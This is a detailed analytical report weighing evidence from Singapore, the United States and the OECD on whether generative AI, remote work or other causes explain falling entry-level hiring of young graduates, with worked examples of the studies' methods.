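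Lim used the graduate survey less carefully. He took 2020, the first pandemic year, as his pre-pandemic benchmark. His figure of one in four graduates who could not secure full-time work also included graduates who were waiting to start a job.

AI may not explain the hesitation, which Lim blamed partly on economic uncertainty. Employers' hiring plans have swung too quickly for AI to be the main reason, since its ability to do office work has not risen and fallen in the same way. The share of firms expecting to hire within three months dropped from 54.6 per cent in February 2026 to 44.6 per cent in March, amid geopolitical tensions. It was 30.5 per cent in August and 42.3 per cent in September.

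A private survey of 599 employers found the weakest hiring outlook since late 2021. In Xinhua's *Singapore hiring outlook falls while demand for AI skills remains strong* (2026), Linda Teo of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup said many firms were waiting for "greater clarity on geopolitical conditions". The outlook had not improved by the next survey, when nearly half of employers planned to keep their headcount steady (Loke, *Singapore employers grow selective as nearly half plan to hold headcount steady*, 2026).

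LinkedIn's figures suggest the same. Entry-level hiring fell by 4.4 per cent over the year, while hiring of managers and senior professionals each fell by about 12 per cent. If AI were replacing beginners but not experienced workers, entry-level hiring should have fallen more. The comparison is not conclusive, because entry-level hiring grew in fields such as teaching and consumer services, which may have hidden losses in fields that use more AI.

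### "Remains uncertain" and "already very clear"

In February 2026 the Ministry of Manpower told Parliament that the impact of AI on entry-level PMET jobs "remains uncertain". Its later statements were more reassuring. In March it said it saw "ongoing restructuring and skills transition" but no broad fall in demand for PMETs due to AI. By August it was saying that AI had so far changed the design of jobs more than it had reduced hiring. In September the health minister, Ong Ye Kung, made a similar point to students and staff at NUS, and CNA based the headline of *AI replacing certain tasks, but not entire jobs* (2026) on his remarks.

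Ong's distinction is less reassuring for new graduates than it seems. Suppose a firm has ten junior analysts who spend 60 per cent of their time collecting and checking data. If software takes over that work, it has replaced tasks and every analyst still has something to do, but the remaining work would fill only four full-time jobs. The firm can give all ten analysts more interesting work, or it can keep four and not replace the others as they leave. The ministry's contrast between redesigning jobs and reducing hiring has the same weakness, since a firm can easily do both.

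The ministry's February statement answered a question about Singapore, while President Tharman's "already very clear" described a global trend, so the two do not contradict each other. The evidence could be strong in the United States but unclear in Singapore, especially as fewer than three in ten Singaporean firms had adopted AI.

The statements are harder to reconcile on what to expect. The president expects Singapore to face the AI challenge early, so an effect already clear elsewhere should also be visible there. The ministry's August reply claimed more than its evidence supported. A rise of 300 in a loosely defined count of vacancies is weak evidence about first jobs. It was also small compared with the 3,600 new graduates still looking for work, a figure that *1 in 5 fresh graduates from autonomous universities still seeking employment* (Fok, 2026) reported alongside it. For Singapore,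 the ministry's February answer remains the most accurate of these statements. The vacancy and firm surveys are too coarse to rule out a serious loss of first jobs in fields such as programming, and the broader fall in hiring has other plausible causes. Payroll records that show young workers' jobs by occupation would allow a better test.

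## US records of young workers in exposed jobs

Three economists at Stanford University have been using US pay records to follow young people's jobs month by month. The records come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients have more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) released the first version of their study in August 2025, as early evidence consistent with AI hurting entry-level workers. In the latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), they extended the records to June 2026 and wrote more cautiously about the cause.

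The study covers only firms that appear in ADP's files in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together they employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. This restriction prevents ADP's new clients from being counted as job growth, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed in those years. Adding those firms back made little difference. ADP matches job titles to standard occupations. About 30 per cent of the sample had no title, and the researchers filled in titles where they could from the same person's other records.

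They then ranked occupations in five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by large language models, a narrower measure than the IMF's index. They also split workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over. The youngest band is the closest match to new graduates, but it includes people who never went to university and some who have been working for several years.

### What a gap of 19 per cent means

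Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of AI putting large numbers of people out of work.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

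The 19 per cent is a gap, not the share of jobs lost. The table below illustrates this with invented head counts, starting with 1,000 young workers, 570 of them in exposed jobs, which is close to the real proportion. One column follows the pattern in the study, and the other shows the same gap with no jobs lost.

| | November 2022 | June 2026, as in the study | June 2026, no jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
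| In exposed jobs | 570 | 507 | 570 |
| In less exposed jobs | 430 | 473 | 531 |
| All young workers | 1,000 | 980 | 1,101 |
| Exposed jobs if they had kept pace | – | 627 | 704 |
| Gap | – | 19% | 19% |

In the study's pattern, exposed jobs end up 120 short of the 627 they would have reached, but only 63 below where they started. The total falls by 20, or 2 per cent, which matches the study's result for the whole age group. A 19 per cent gap would mean a 19 per cent loss of exposed jobs only if the less exposed jobs had not grown.

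The comparison may also count some people twice. The less exposed jobs gained 43 workers. If all 43 would otherwise have gone into exposed work, each of them lowers one side of the comparison and raises the other. That shift alone would produce a gap of 16 per cent, with no change in the total number of jobs. It would still be bad for graduates who wanted office jobs and ended up in warehouses, but they would not be out of work.

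By this measure the gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Press reports of earlier versions gave other figures, with a headline 13 per cent from the first version and 16 per cent from the November revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Both were calculated differently from the 19 per cent, so the three figures do not form a trend.

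### Fewer hires, and jobs where AI does the task

The gap came from hiring rather than dismissals, much as Jamus Lim argued about Singapore. The researchers counted a hire whenever someone appeared at a firm who had not been there the month before, and a separation whenever someone disappeared. Both rates have fallen for every age group since 2022. For young workers, the separation rate in highly exposed jobs dropped as far as the rate in barely exposed jobs, or further.

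Pay changed very little, again as in Singapore. Starting salaries for young recruits show no obvious relationship with exposure. However, the ADP figures cover only base pay and omit bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The strongest evidence that AI plays a part comes from how people use it. The AI company Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude, sorted by whether the user delegates the task or collaborates with Claude on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included delegation, collaboration and total use in the same calculation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more delegation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The association weakened steadily with age and was under 1 point for workers over 50. Collaboration was associated with slightly faster growth for workers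 over 40.

Higher interest rates or a slump in technology would not obviously produce that pattern. The decline for exposed young workers was also sharpest, at about 19 per cent, in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce. This is weaker evidence, because those states may differ in other ways.

### Comparing jobs within the same firm

A firm in trouble cuts hiring whatever software it uses. If young people in exposed jobs happen to work for firms that are doing badly, the simple gap will blame AI for the firms' problems. The researchers therefore also estimated a model that compares jobs within the same firm:

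$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t}$$

Here *y* is the number of young workers firm *f* employs in exposure group *q* in month *t*. The term α captures the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β captures anything that affects the whole firm in that month, such as losing a large customer. The remaining term, γ, is the change that exposed jobs share across firms.

Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, and loses a big contract. If both groups shrink to 80, β accounts for the whole drop and γ is zero. If the exposed group shrinks to 70 instead, the model attributes the drop from 100 to 80 to the firm's bad year, and the remaining relative decline of 12.5 per cent (70 against 80) to exposure.

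The 13 and 16 per cent figures came from this model, which has proved less robust than the simple gap. In 2026 the researchers improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing titles. Using the original rules on which firms to include, they now estimate about 5 per cent for the most exposed fifth, which is less than half the earlier estimate and not statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is about 12 per cent and is statistically significant. With looser rules on firm size, the two estimates are about 7 and 11 per cent, and both are statistically significant.

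The simple gap of 19 per cent needs no modelling choices, which is why the researchers now lead with it. But it does not adjust for shocks that hit whole firms, so it may partly reflect them. The within-firm results still point to a decline, though a smaller one. In those results the most exposed jobs no longer show the largest effect, which fits poorly with the AI explanation.

### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

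Exposure scores show where AI could be used, but Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tried to find the firms that were using it. The two Harvard economists used LinkedIn résumés for about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025, along with almost 200 million job adverts. They searched the adverts for words connected with generative AI, then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build the technology into the firm's work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one such advert.

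By March 2025 they had found 10,433 adopters. These made up 3.7 per cent of the firms but about 16 per cent of the employment, because large firms adopted first.

Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. A stricter test compared juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes any shock that affects both equally, and also showed a drop of roughly 9 per cent.

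Slower hiring accounts for the fall here too. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted, but the drop in hiring outweighed this. After 2023, these firms' adverts for junior jobs became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, while adverts for senior jobs showed no such change. This is closer to direct evidence of AI replacing beginners' work than anything in the payroll records.

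The effect on the whole labour market could still be small. Firms that adopted AI have 16 per cent of employment, so if they employ juniors in the same proportion as other firms, a 9 per cent fall in their junior jobs removes about 1.4 per cent of all junior jobs. Some of the people they turned away may also have found work at other firms. The method puts firms whose employees use chatbots without an official project in the comparison group, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

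Junior employment started to fall in the first months of 2023, which seems too early for software to have taken over the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms hired less because they expected AI to do these jobs soon, but they could not test this. If they are right, and firms expected too much of AI too soon, part of the decline could reverse. Tharman, in arguing for permanent support, assumes that demand for beginners will stay low.

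### Whether the decline started too early

Fortune reported in June 2026 that critics objected to the Stanford study as soon as it appeared. Their most obvious complaint is that US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and that exposed jobs were already falling behind others by then.

The Stanford researchers have conceded part of this. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply, they reported that once they remove shocks to whole firms, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. They think other causes explain at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 is easier to believe, because firms had had time to put the tools to use. Hosseini and Lichtinger agree on who lost out, but they found a break in early 2023, about a year earlier, even though they also allowed for shocks to each firm.

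Brynjolfsson and colleagues have fairly good evidence that interest rates explain little of the relative fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI. Using earlier research on how employment in each occupation responds to rate changes, they found that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to borrowing costs and barely exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, or 17.8 after allowing for interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates started to fall.

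They acknowledge weaknesses in their measure of sensitivity to interest rates. It is based on rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and does not separate young workers from old. It could easily miss the effect of higher rates on a software company that had relied on investors' money. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead checked whether junior employment at firms that adopted AI responds unusually to surprise central bank decisions, and found no evidence that it does.

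### The technology boom

Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, and then all technology firms, and the results stayed much the same. The end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

They also measured how much of the fall merely undid the pandemic boom. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points brought it back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the other 17 took it well below that. If the boom had simply been unwinding, the drop should have stopped near the old level.

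Education is a bigger problem for the study, because exposed occupations employ far more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank from 17.9 points to 9.1. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it fell to 8.0 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt young people in educated work. It could also mean that AI is hurting them because it is good at what universities teach, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. Among occupations that employ few graduates, employment of young people also fell in the exposed ones while it grew in the least exposed, which poor university teaching can hardly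 explain. But in the occupations that matter most for Tharman's warning, where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell overall, with only a small difference between more and less exposed jobs.

Newer work follows graduates by what they studied. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper from September, found that for new graduates with the most exposed degrees, employment just after university fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This is consistent with the steady pay in the ADP records, which compare pay within groups of occupations and so miss what graduates lose by ending up in a different group. The result is also clearer than that of Singapore's survey, in which engineering fell about as far as computing.

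Two other assessments that month also partly blamed AI. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas concluded that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, a review of research on degrees and earnings, Hill (2026) thought that the case for blaming AI had become stronger but that the correction in technology hiring was still part of the explanation.

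### Whether ADP's clients resemble the country

The firms in the payroll sample are larger than the average American employer, more often in manufacturing and wholesale, and more reliant on exposed occupations. To test how much this matters, the researchers repeated the comparison using 2022 to 2024 data from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The figures are the percentage-point change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus the change in the least exposed fifth.

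| Sector | ADP sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

Nationally the gap is small and could be zero. Part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it adjusts for immigration in the 2024 survey. Counting respondents without those adjustments roughly doubles the national gap to 4.7 points, still far short of 13.2.

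The agreement in professional, information and financial services is more informative than the total, because many graduates hope to start there. By contrast, schools, hospitals and government offices took on more young people in exposed jobs. So a young person who failed to get an administrative job in a bank may have found one in a hospital that does not use ADP. Applying the 19 per cent to the whole country would be a mistake, and the researchers warn against it.

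### Young workers without degrees

In a June 2026 post in its *Class of 2026* series, the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compared graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who had no four-year degree. On a scale where the average occupation scores zero, the graduates' jobs had a mean AI exposure of 1.00 and the others' jobs −0.61. Unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years, whereas graduates should have fared worse if AI were driving the weak job market.

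The Economic Policy Institute found that 85 per cent of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023. In a companion post, it reported that the information sector, one of those most often linked with AI, employs only 2.3 per cent of young graduates, and that hiring had slowed across industries. In its view, young people are struggling because of this slowdown and because few workers are leaving their jobs.

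This is good evidence against the idea that AI explains the whole slump, but much weaker evidence against the narrower claim that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in exposed jobs. The 3.1 per cent growth across all professional occupations includes workers of every age, so it could hide a fall among the youngest. The two groups could also have suffered for different reasons, with AI holding back young analysts while high interest rates held back young builders.

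The Stanford results conflict somewhat with the evidence that young people without degrees are having more trouble finding work, because employment of young people in less exposed jobs grew by 10 per cent in the ADP sample. Both can be true if the number of people looking for jobs grew faster than the number of jobs. Firms that survived from 2021 to 2026 also probably grew faster than the rest, which would make employment growth in less exposed jobs look stronger in the sample than it was nationally.

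### Whether demand for graduates fell for the first time in a century

AsiaOne reported two claims by Tharman about the United States, one about demand for graduates and one about their wage premium. Both closely match a paper by José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín, who found the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates in a series that begins in 1914. The economics blog Marginal Revolution published the abstract a few weeks before the panel, in a post titled *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). The paper is very probably Tharman's source, though the only evidence is the close match.

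Nobody observes demand directly. Economists infer it from pay and from the number of graduates, using a framework that Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, applies to American wages since the nineteenth century. In its simplest form it is

$$D = \sigma \ln\frac{w_C}{w_H} + \ln\frac{S_C}{S_H}$$

where *w* is the wage and *S* the supply of workers with a college degree (*C*) or a high-school education (*H*). The symbol σ measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other, and *D* is relative demand. If graduates become more plentiful and their pay advantage still grows, employers must want them more. If the advantage shrinks by more than the extra supply can explain, demand has fallen.

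According to the abstract, the wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. If these figures are natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, graduates earned about 87 per cent more than people without degrees in 2022 and about 78 per cent more in 2026. If σ is 1.6, the 0.051 fall in the premium lowers *D* by about 0.08. If the relative supply of graduates also grew by 0.05 over the same years, demand fell by about 0.03 overall.

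The president's statement about demand has support, but it is less precise than the research. The calculation concerns demand for graduates relative to other workers, which can fall even when employers want more graduates than before. It also covers graduates of all ages, most of whom had their first job long ago. The result depends on σ, which measures how easily firms can replace graduates with other workers. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes research by Bengali, Valletta and Zhao showing that this has become easier, so a calculation that keeps σ fixed can misjudge what happened to demand.

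Tharman's claim about the wage premium is better supported. The premium fell nine percentage points in four years, a large drop for a figure that usually changes slowly, though it is still high. According to the Minneapolis Fed, new technology has favoured graduates less in this century than it did before, so some of the pressure on their pay began before chatbots.

Even on the paper's own figures, AI exposure accounts for only roughly 28 per cent of the recent drop in the premium. Wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations after 2022, with an estimated difference of 0.086, or about 8 per cent, between no exposure and full exposure, but graduates' jobs are only somewhat more exposed than other people's. The paper calls the pattern noncausal, and the Marginal Revolution blogger who posted the abstract did not think AI was driving it. In other work, summarised in IESE's *How AI is depressing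 wages and job mobility* (2025), the same three economists found that junior employees in exposed fields had suffered most.

### What has happened to recent graduates

Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures show that recent graduates' unemployment rate rose to 5.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and that 42.5 per cent of those in work were underemployed, meaning that their jobs did not usually require a degree. The economist Georgios Petropoulos wrote in an opinion piece for HSJ Chronicle, *It's time to address the looming crisis in entry-level work*, that this was the highest underemployment rate since the pandemic. By June 2026 underemployment was about 41 per cent, and recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than the average worker, according to *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (2026).

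The Economic Policy Institute points out that underemployment was higher than it is now both after the 2008 financial crisis and in 2017. With or without AI, many American graduates have long started in jobs below their qualifications.

Graduates' difficulty finding a first job also predates ChatGPT. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the share of unemployed young graduates who find work in a given month has been falling since about 2000, as Fox Business' *Recent college grads are losing their edge in the job market* reported. Young graduates' advantage over young people with only a high-school education, measured by the gap in unemployment rates, is now the smallest since the late 1970s. AI may have worsened the decline in job-finding since 2022, but New York Fed economists attribute most of the recent rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work.

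## The study that points to remote work instead of AI

The New York Fed estimate comes from a brief by Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, which attributes 64 per cent of the rise since 2019 to remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes a similar argument about hiring in four countries. The press has credited this paper to "Warwick and Oxford". Peter John Lambert works at the University of Warwick and the London School of Economics, and Yannick Schindler works at the Ellison Institute of Technology, which is in Oxford but is not part of the University of Oxford.

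The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* made the result sound more conclusive than it is. In the paper, Lambert and Schindler call it "premature" to blame AI, but they do not rule out a strong effect from AI.

### Why working from home could hurt beginners

A firm that hires a graduate pays for training now, hoping to have an experienced employee later. Much of the training is informal. Beginners overhear a colleague handling a difficult client, or ask a question across the desk. If the team works from home, somebody has to schedule these exchanges, so beginners take up more of their seniors' time and learn more slowly.

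Lambert and Schindler put both costs into a model. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a junior employee to the firm is

$$V_J = \frac{m - w + \lambda V_S}{r + \lambda + \delta}$$

Here *m* is what the junior produces in a year, minus the cost of senior time spent supervising, and *w* is the wage. *V_S* is the value of a senior employee, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, *r* is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

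Suppose a senior is worth £100,000 to the firm, a junior brings in £5,000 a year more than their wage, λ is 0.3, and *r* and δ add up to 0.2. The junior is then worth (5,000 + 30,000) ÷ 0.5, or £70,000. If remote work cuts the yearly surplus to £1,000 and λ to 0.2, the junior's value drops to £52,500. The firm then has good reason to hire someone experienced instead, even though software hasn't taken over any of the junior's work.

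There is decent evidence for the mechanism. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company and found that those who sat near their teammates received 18.3 per cent more feedback. The economist David Deming adds, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, that senior engineers in that study wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring. He also thinks remote work makes it easier to recruit experienced people who live far away, which weakens the case for training beginners.

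### The data and the two scores

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, which the data company Revelio Labs assembled from online résumés, and 407 million job adverts from Lightcast. Both sets cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019.

The researchers defined "junior" hires broadly, as those in the bottom two of Revelio's seniority levels. These levels made up 66.9 per cent of American hires in 2019, so they include many people well past their first job. For job adverts, the researchers counted as junior those that asked for no more than three years' experience. They also left out teaching and social work, which many graduates enter.

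Each occupation has two scores. The remote-work score is the share of its job adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day a week away from the office. The AI score, from the same index that the Stanford researchers used, is the share of its tasks that generative AI could help someone finish in half the time or less. The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

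### Separating two traits that go together

Because of this overlap, a study that looks only at AI exposure may be measuring remote work without knowing it. Lambert and Schindler therefore estimated both effects at once:

$$y_{it} = \beta_W (W_i \times Post_t) + \beta_A (A_i \times Post_t) + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The outcome *y* is the junior share of hires in group *i* at time *t*. *W* and *A* are the group's remote-work and AI scores, and *Post* is 0 for 2017 to 2019 and 1 for 2023 to 2025. α accounts for the group's usual junior share, δ accounts for changes common to all groups, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The table gives the results when each group is one broad occupation within one firm. The figures are percentage-point changes in the junior share for each standard deviation of the score.

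| | Each score alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires: remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Junior share of hires: AI exposure | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Adverts asking for up to 3 years: remote work | −1.10 | −1.15 |
| Adverts asking for up to 3 years: AI exposure | −0.80 | +0.06 |

The remote-work effect hardly changes, while most of the AI effect disappears. This is because a group that scores one standard deviation higher on AI typically scores about 0.7 higher on remote work, which alone lowers its junior share by about 1.1 points (0.7 × 1.57). Adding the remaining AI effect of 0.45 gives almost all of the 1.59 points that AI exposure seemed to explain by itself.

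By 2025, the junior share of hires had fallen 4 to 5 percentage points more in a job that is often remote, such as financial analyst, than in one that rarely is, such as construction carpenter. Relative to carpenters, about one in 20 analyst hires went to a more experienced person instead of a junior one. The estimate excludes any fall common to both occupations, because δ removes it.

The AI estimate is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about −1.4 to +0.5, so the true effect could be nearly as large as remote work's.

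### The jobs that could decide the question

Both explanations predict fewer junior software developers, because the work is exposed to AI and can be done from home. Jobs with only one of those traits are more informative. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should have fallen among receptionists, who are exposed to AI but work on site. Lawyers can work from home but are less exposed to AI, so their junior hiring should have fallen if remote work is the cause.

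The two-by-two comparison below is derived from Lambert and Schindler's estimates, though they did not publish it themselves. The figures are changes in the junior share of hires, in percentage points, relative to jobs with neither trait. They assume scores one standard deviation above or below average, and the named jobs are only examples.

| | More exposed to AI | Less exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
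| Often remote | −4.0 (software developers) | −3.1 (lawyers) |
| Mostly on site | −0.9 (receptionists) | 0 (electricians) |

These figures point to remote work much more strongly than to AI, and the 0.9 for exposed on-site jobs is not statistically different from zero. But few occupations have only one of these traits, and the exposed on-site ones are mostly clerical, such as bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. When the researchers dropped office and administrative jobs from the hiring data, the effects became almost equal, at −1.14 for remote work and −1.03 for AI, and both were statistically significant. Few graduates want a clerical career, so the results without those jobs may better reflect the jobs Tharman had in mind.

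The results also depend on the choice of AI score. With a version of the index by Felten and colleagues, whose work underlies the IMF's 40 per cent figure, the AI effect was −0.88 and significant, compared with −1.36 for remote work. Remote work still has the stronger effect in most of the paper's many checks, but the claim that the AI effect disappears is much less secure.

Another problem is that the study measures the junior share of hiring. Suppose a company used to hire ten clerks a year, eight of them juniors, and now hires five, four of them juniors. Junior hiring has halved, but the junior share is still 80 per cent. If AI reduces hiring at every level of an occupation, this method won't detect it. The abstract of the September version of Lambert and Schindler's paper refers to a "relative decline" in early-career hiring, which is more accurate.

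### Firms that actually offered remote work

The remote-work score only measures whether a job could be done remotely, so Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that did and did not advertise remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. They matched the firms on both scores. The junior share of hires later fell by about 1 percentage point more at the firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs.

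This is better evidence than the scores, but the researchers had no matching record of which firms adopted AI. Deming cites work by Gregor Schubert showing that firms that took up remote-work technology in the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI afterwards, so some of the fall at "remote" firms could come from AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger did identify the firms adopting AI, but their result may include some of the effect of remote work.

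Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, made a similar objection in comments to Lichtenberg (2026), in *What if remote work—or the millennial boss...*. He said the paper had "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker measures of AI use. He does not defend the AI explanation either, since employers tell him that AI is mainly an excuse. In his own group interviews with about 760 employees of a financial company, managers and new recruits said that juniors "were lost much longer" when teams worked remotely, which supports the mechanism.

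### Timing

Deming notes that the junior share of hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Only 5.4 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by early 2024, so AI is unlikely to have caused the early part of the fall, unless firms were hiring fewer juniors in anticipation of it.

The timing is also a problem for the remote-work explanation. Offices emptied in March 2020, but the sharpest fall in junior hiring began in late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring only once emergency remote work had become permanent, over 2022 and 2023. That is plausible, and in some of their estimates the share of job adverts open to less experienced people began falling in about 2020. But with a delay of two years or more, other causes could have contributed, including the end of the hiring boom.

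### Replies from researchers who still see an AI effect

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work scores to the Stanford payroll analysis, the gap in employment growth between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 percentage points. Young people's employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, both in jobs that people can do from home and in jobs that they can't. Remote work alone can't easily explain the result for on-site jobs.

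They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They think the results differ mainly because their own data came from payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler's came from online profiles and job adverts. They also defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used Revelio's seniority levels. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the better match for a question about graduates, although the payroll sample has its own coverage problems.

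*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports a result between the two. Its estimated fall in employment among workers under 30 barely changes after adjusting for how much remote work grew in each occupation, but also adjusting for the level of remote work cuts the estimate by a third to a half. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which reviews these conflicting studies, treats the size of AI's effect on demand for juniors as unresolved. That seems right, though the payroll results make it hard to argue that remote work explains the whole decline.

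### Whether it applies to Singapore

Two commentaries have used the paper to explain Singapore's weak graduate market. In TechNode Global, Marcus Loh, a director at a Singapore technology firm, called blaming AI "a lazy explanation", but conceded that the study does not cover Singapore. HCAMag's *Is AI really killing Singapore's entry-level jobs* cited national guidelines that require employers to consider requests for flexible work, and a rising share of job adverts that mention remote work.

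The guidelines cannot have started the decline, because they took effect in December 2024, after more than half of the fall in graduates' full-time permanent employment since 2022. HCAMag also cites LinkedIn data showing that employers in Singapore prefer entry-level staff to work on site. This could mean that firms understand the training problem and have partly solved it, but a graduate in the office learns little if the senior staff are at home.

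A large share of Singapore's jobs are the kind of office work in which both effects should be strongest, so the mechanism could well operate there. But Singapore's graduate results do not clearly fit either explanation. Accountants rank near the top on both scores, yet accountancy graduates were among the most successful in 2025, and engineering graduates have lost more ground since 2022 than computing graduates. The Institute for Adult Learning's *AI is reshaping entry-level jobs* (2026) describes an analysis of 15.3 million job adverts in which entry-level posts became a smaller share of vacancies in both Singapore and the United States after generative AI appeared. The article does not estimate the effect of remote work separately, so its results cannot show which of the two caused the decline.

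The remote-work effect is also not equally clear in all four countries that Lambert and Schindler studied. It appears in the hiring records of all four, but not in British job adverts. In one set of British hiring estimates, AI exposure had a significant effect of its own. Because the result varies between Britain and America, it needs testing before anyone applies it to Singapore.

### Both causes together

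Deming thinks remote work and AI acted in sequence. Working from home forced firms to put office routines into shared documents, support tickets and message threads, and this written record later made the work easier to automate.

Lambert and Schindler's formula gives another reason why AI and remote work might reinforce each other. In the earlier example, suppose AI takes over junior work worth £5,000 a year. The junior's value to the firm falls by £10,000 if the team is in the office (5,000 ÷ 0.5), but by £12,500 if it works from home (5,000 ÷ 0.4). The loss is larger at home because the junior learns more slowly there, and so spends longer doing the work that AI has made less valuable.

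So far the hiring data do not show this. Lambert and Schindler tested whether jobs with both traits lost more juniors than the separate effects would predict. They found no extra loss in the firm-level data, and in the occupation-level data the loss was smaller than predicted. Their records end in 2025, though, and Deming thinks May of that year, when Anthropic released its programming agent Claude Code, is a better starting date for AI's effect on junior work than the release of ChatGPT.

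## Young graduates in Europe, Canada and the wider OECD

Tharman said that the fall in demand for graduates was becoming clear "across the board in the US and elsewhere". The most detailed evidence is American. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19 per cent gap in the US between young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI and in less exposed jobs. If AI is the cause, other rich countries should show a similar pattern, because their firms can buy the same software.

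The broadest comparison comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. In its annual jobs report, the *Employment Outlook*, published in July 2026, the OECD (2026) concluded that the role of large language models in young people's difficulties in starting work "appears to be limited".

### How the OECD measures the gap

The OECD subtracts the unemployment rate of working-age people from that of recent graduates. It defines recent graduates as people aged 23 to 29 who have at least a bachelor's degree and are no longer studying. Working-age people are those aged 15 to 64 (16 to 64 in the United States) who are not students.

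If 6 per cent of recent graduates and 4 per cent of all workers are unemployed, the gap is 2 percentage points. A recession that adds 2 points to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, so a widening gap means something is hurting young graduates more than other workers. The measure misses graduates who have settled for work below their qualifications or gone back to university. It also includes 29-year-olds who may have started their first job seven years ago.

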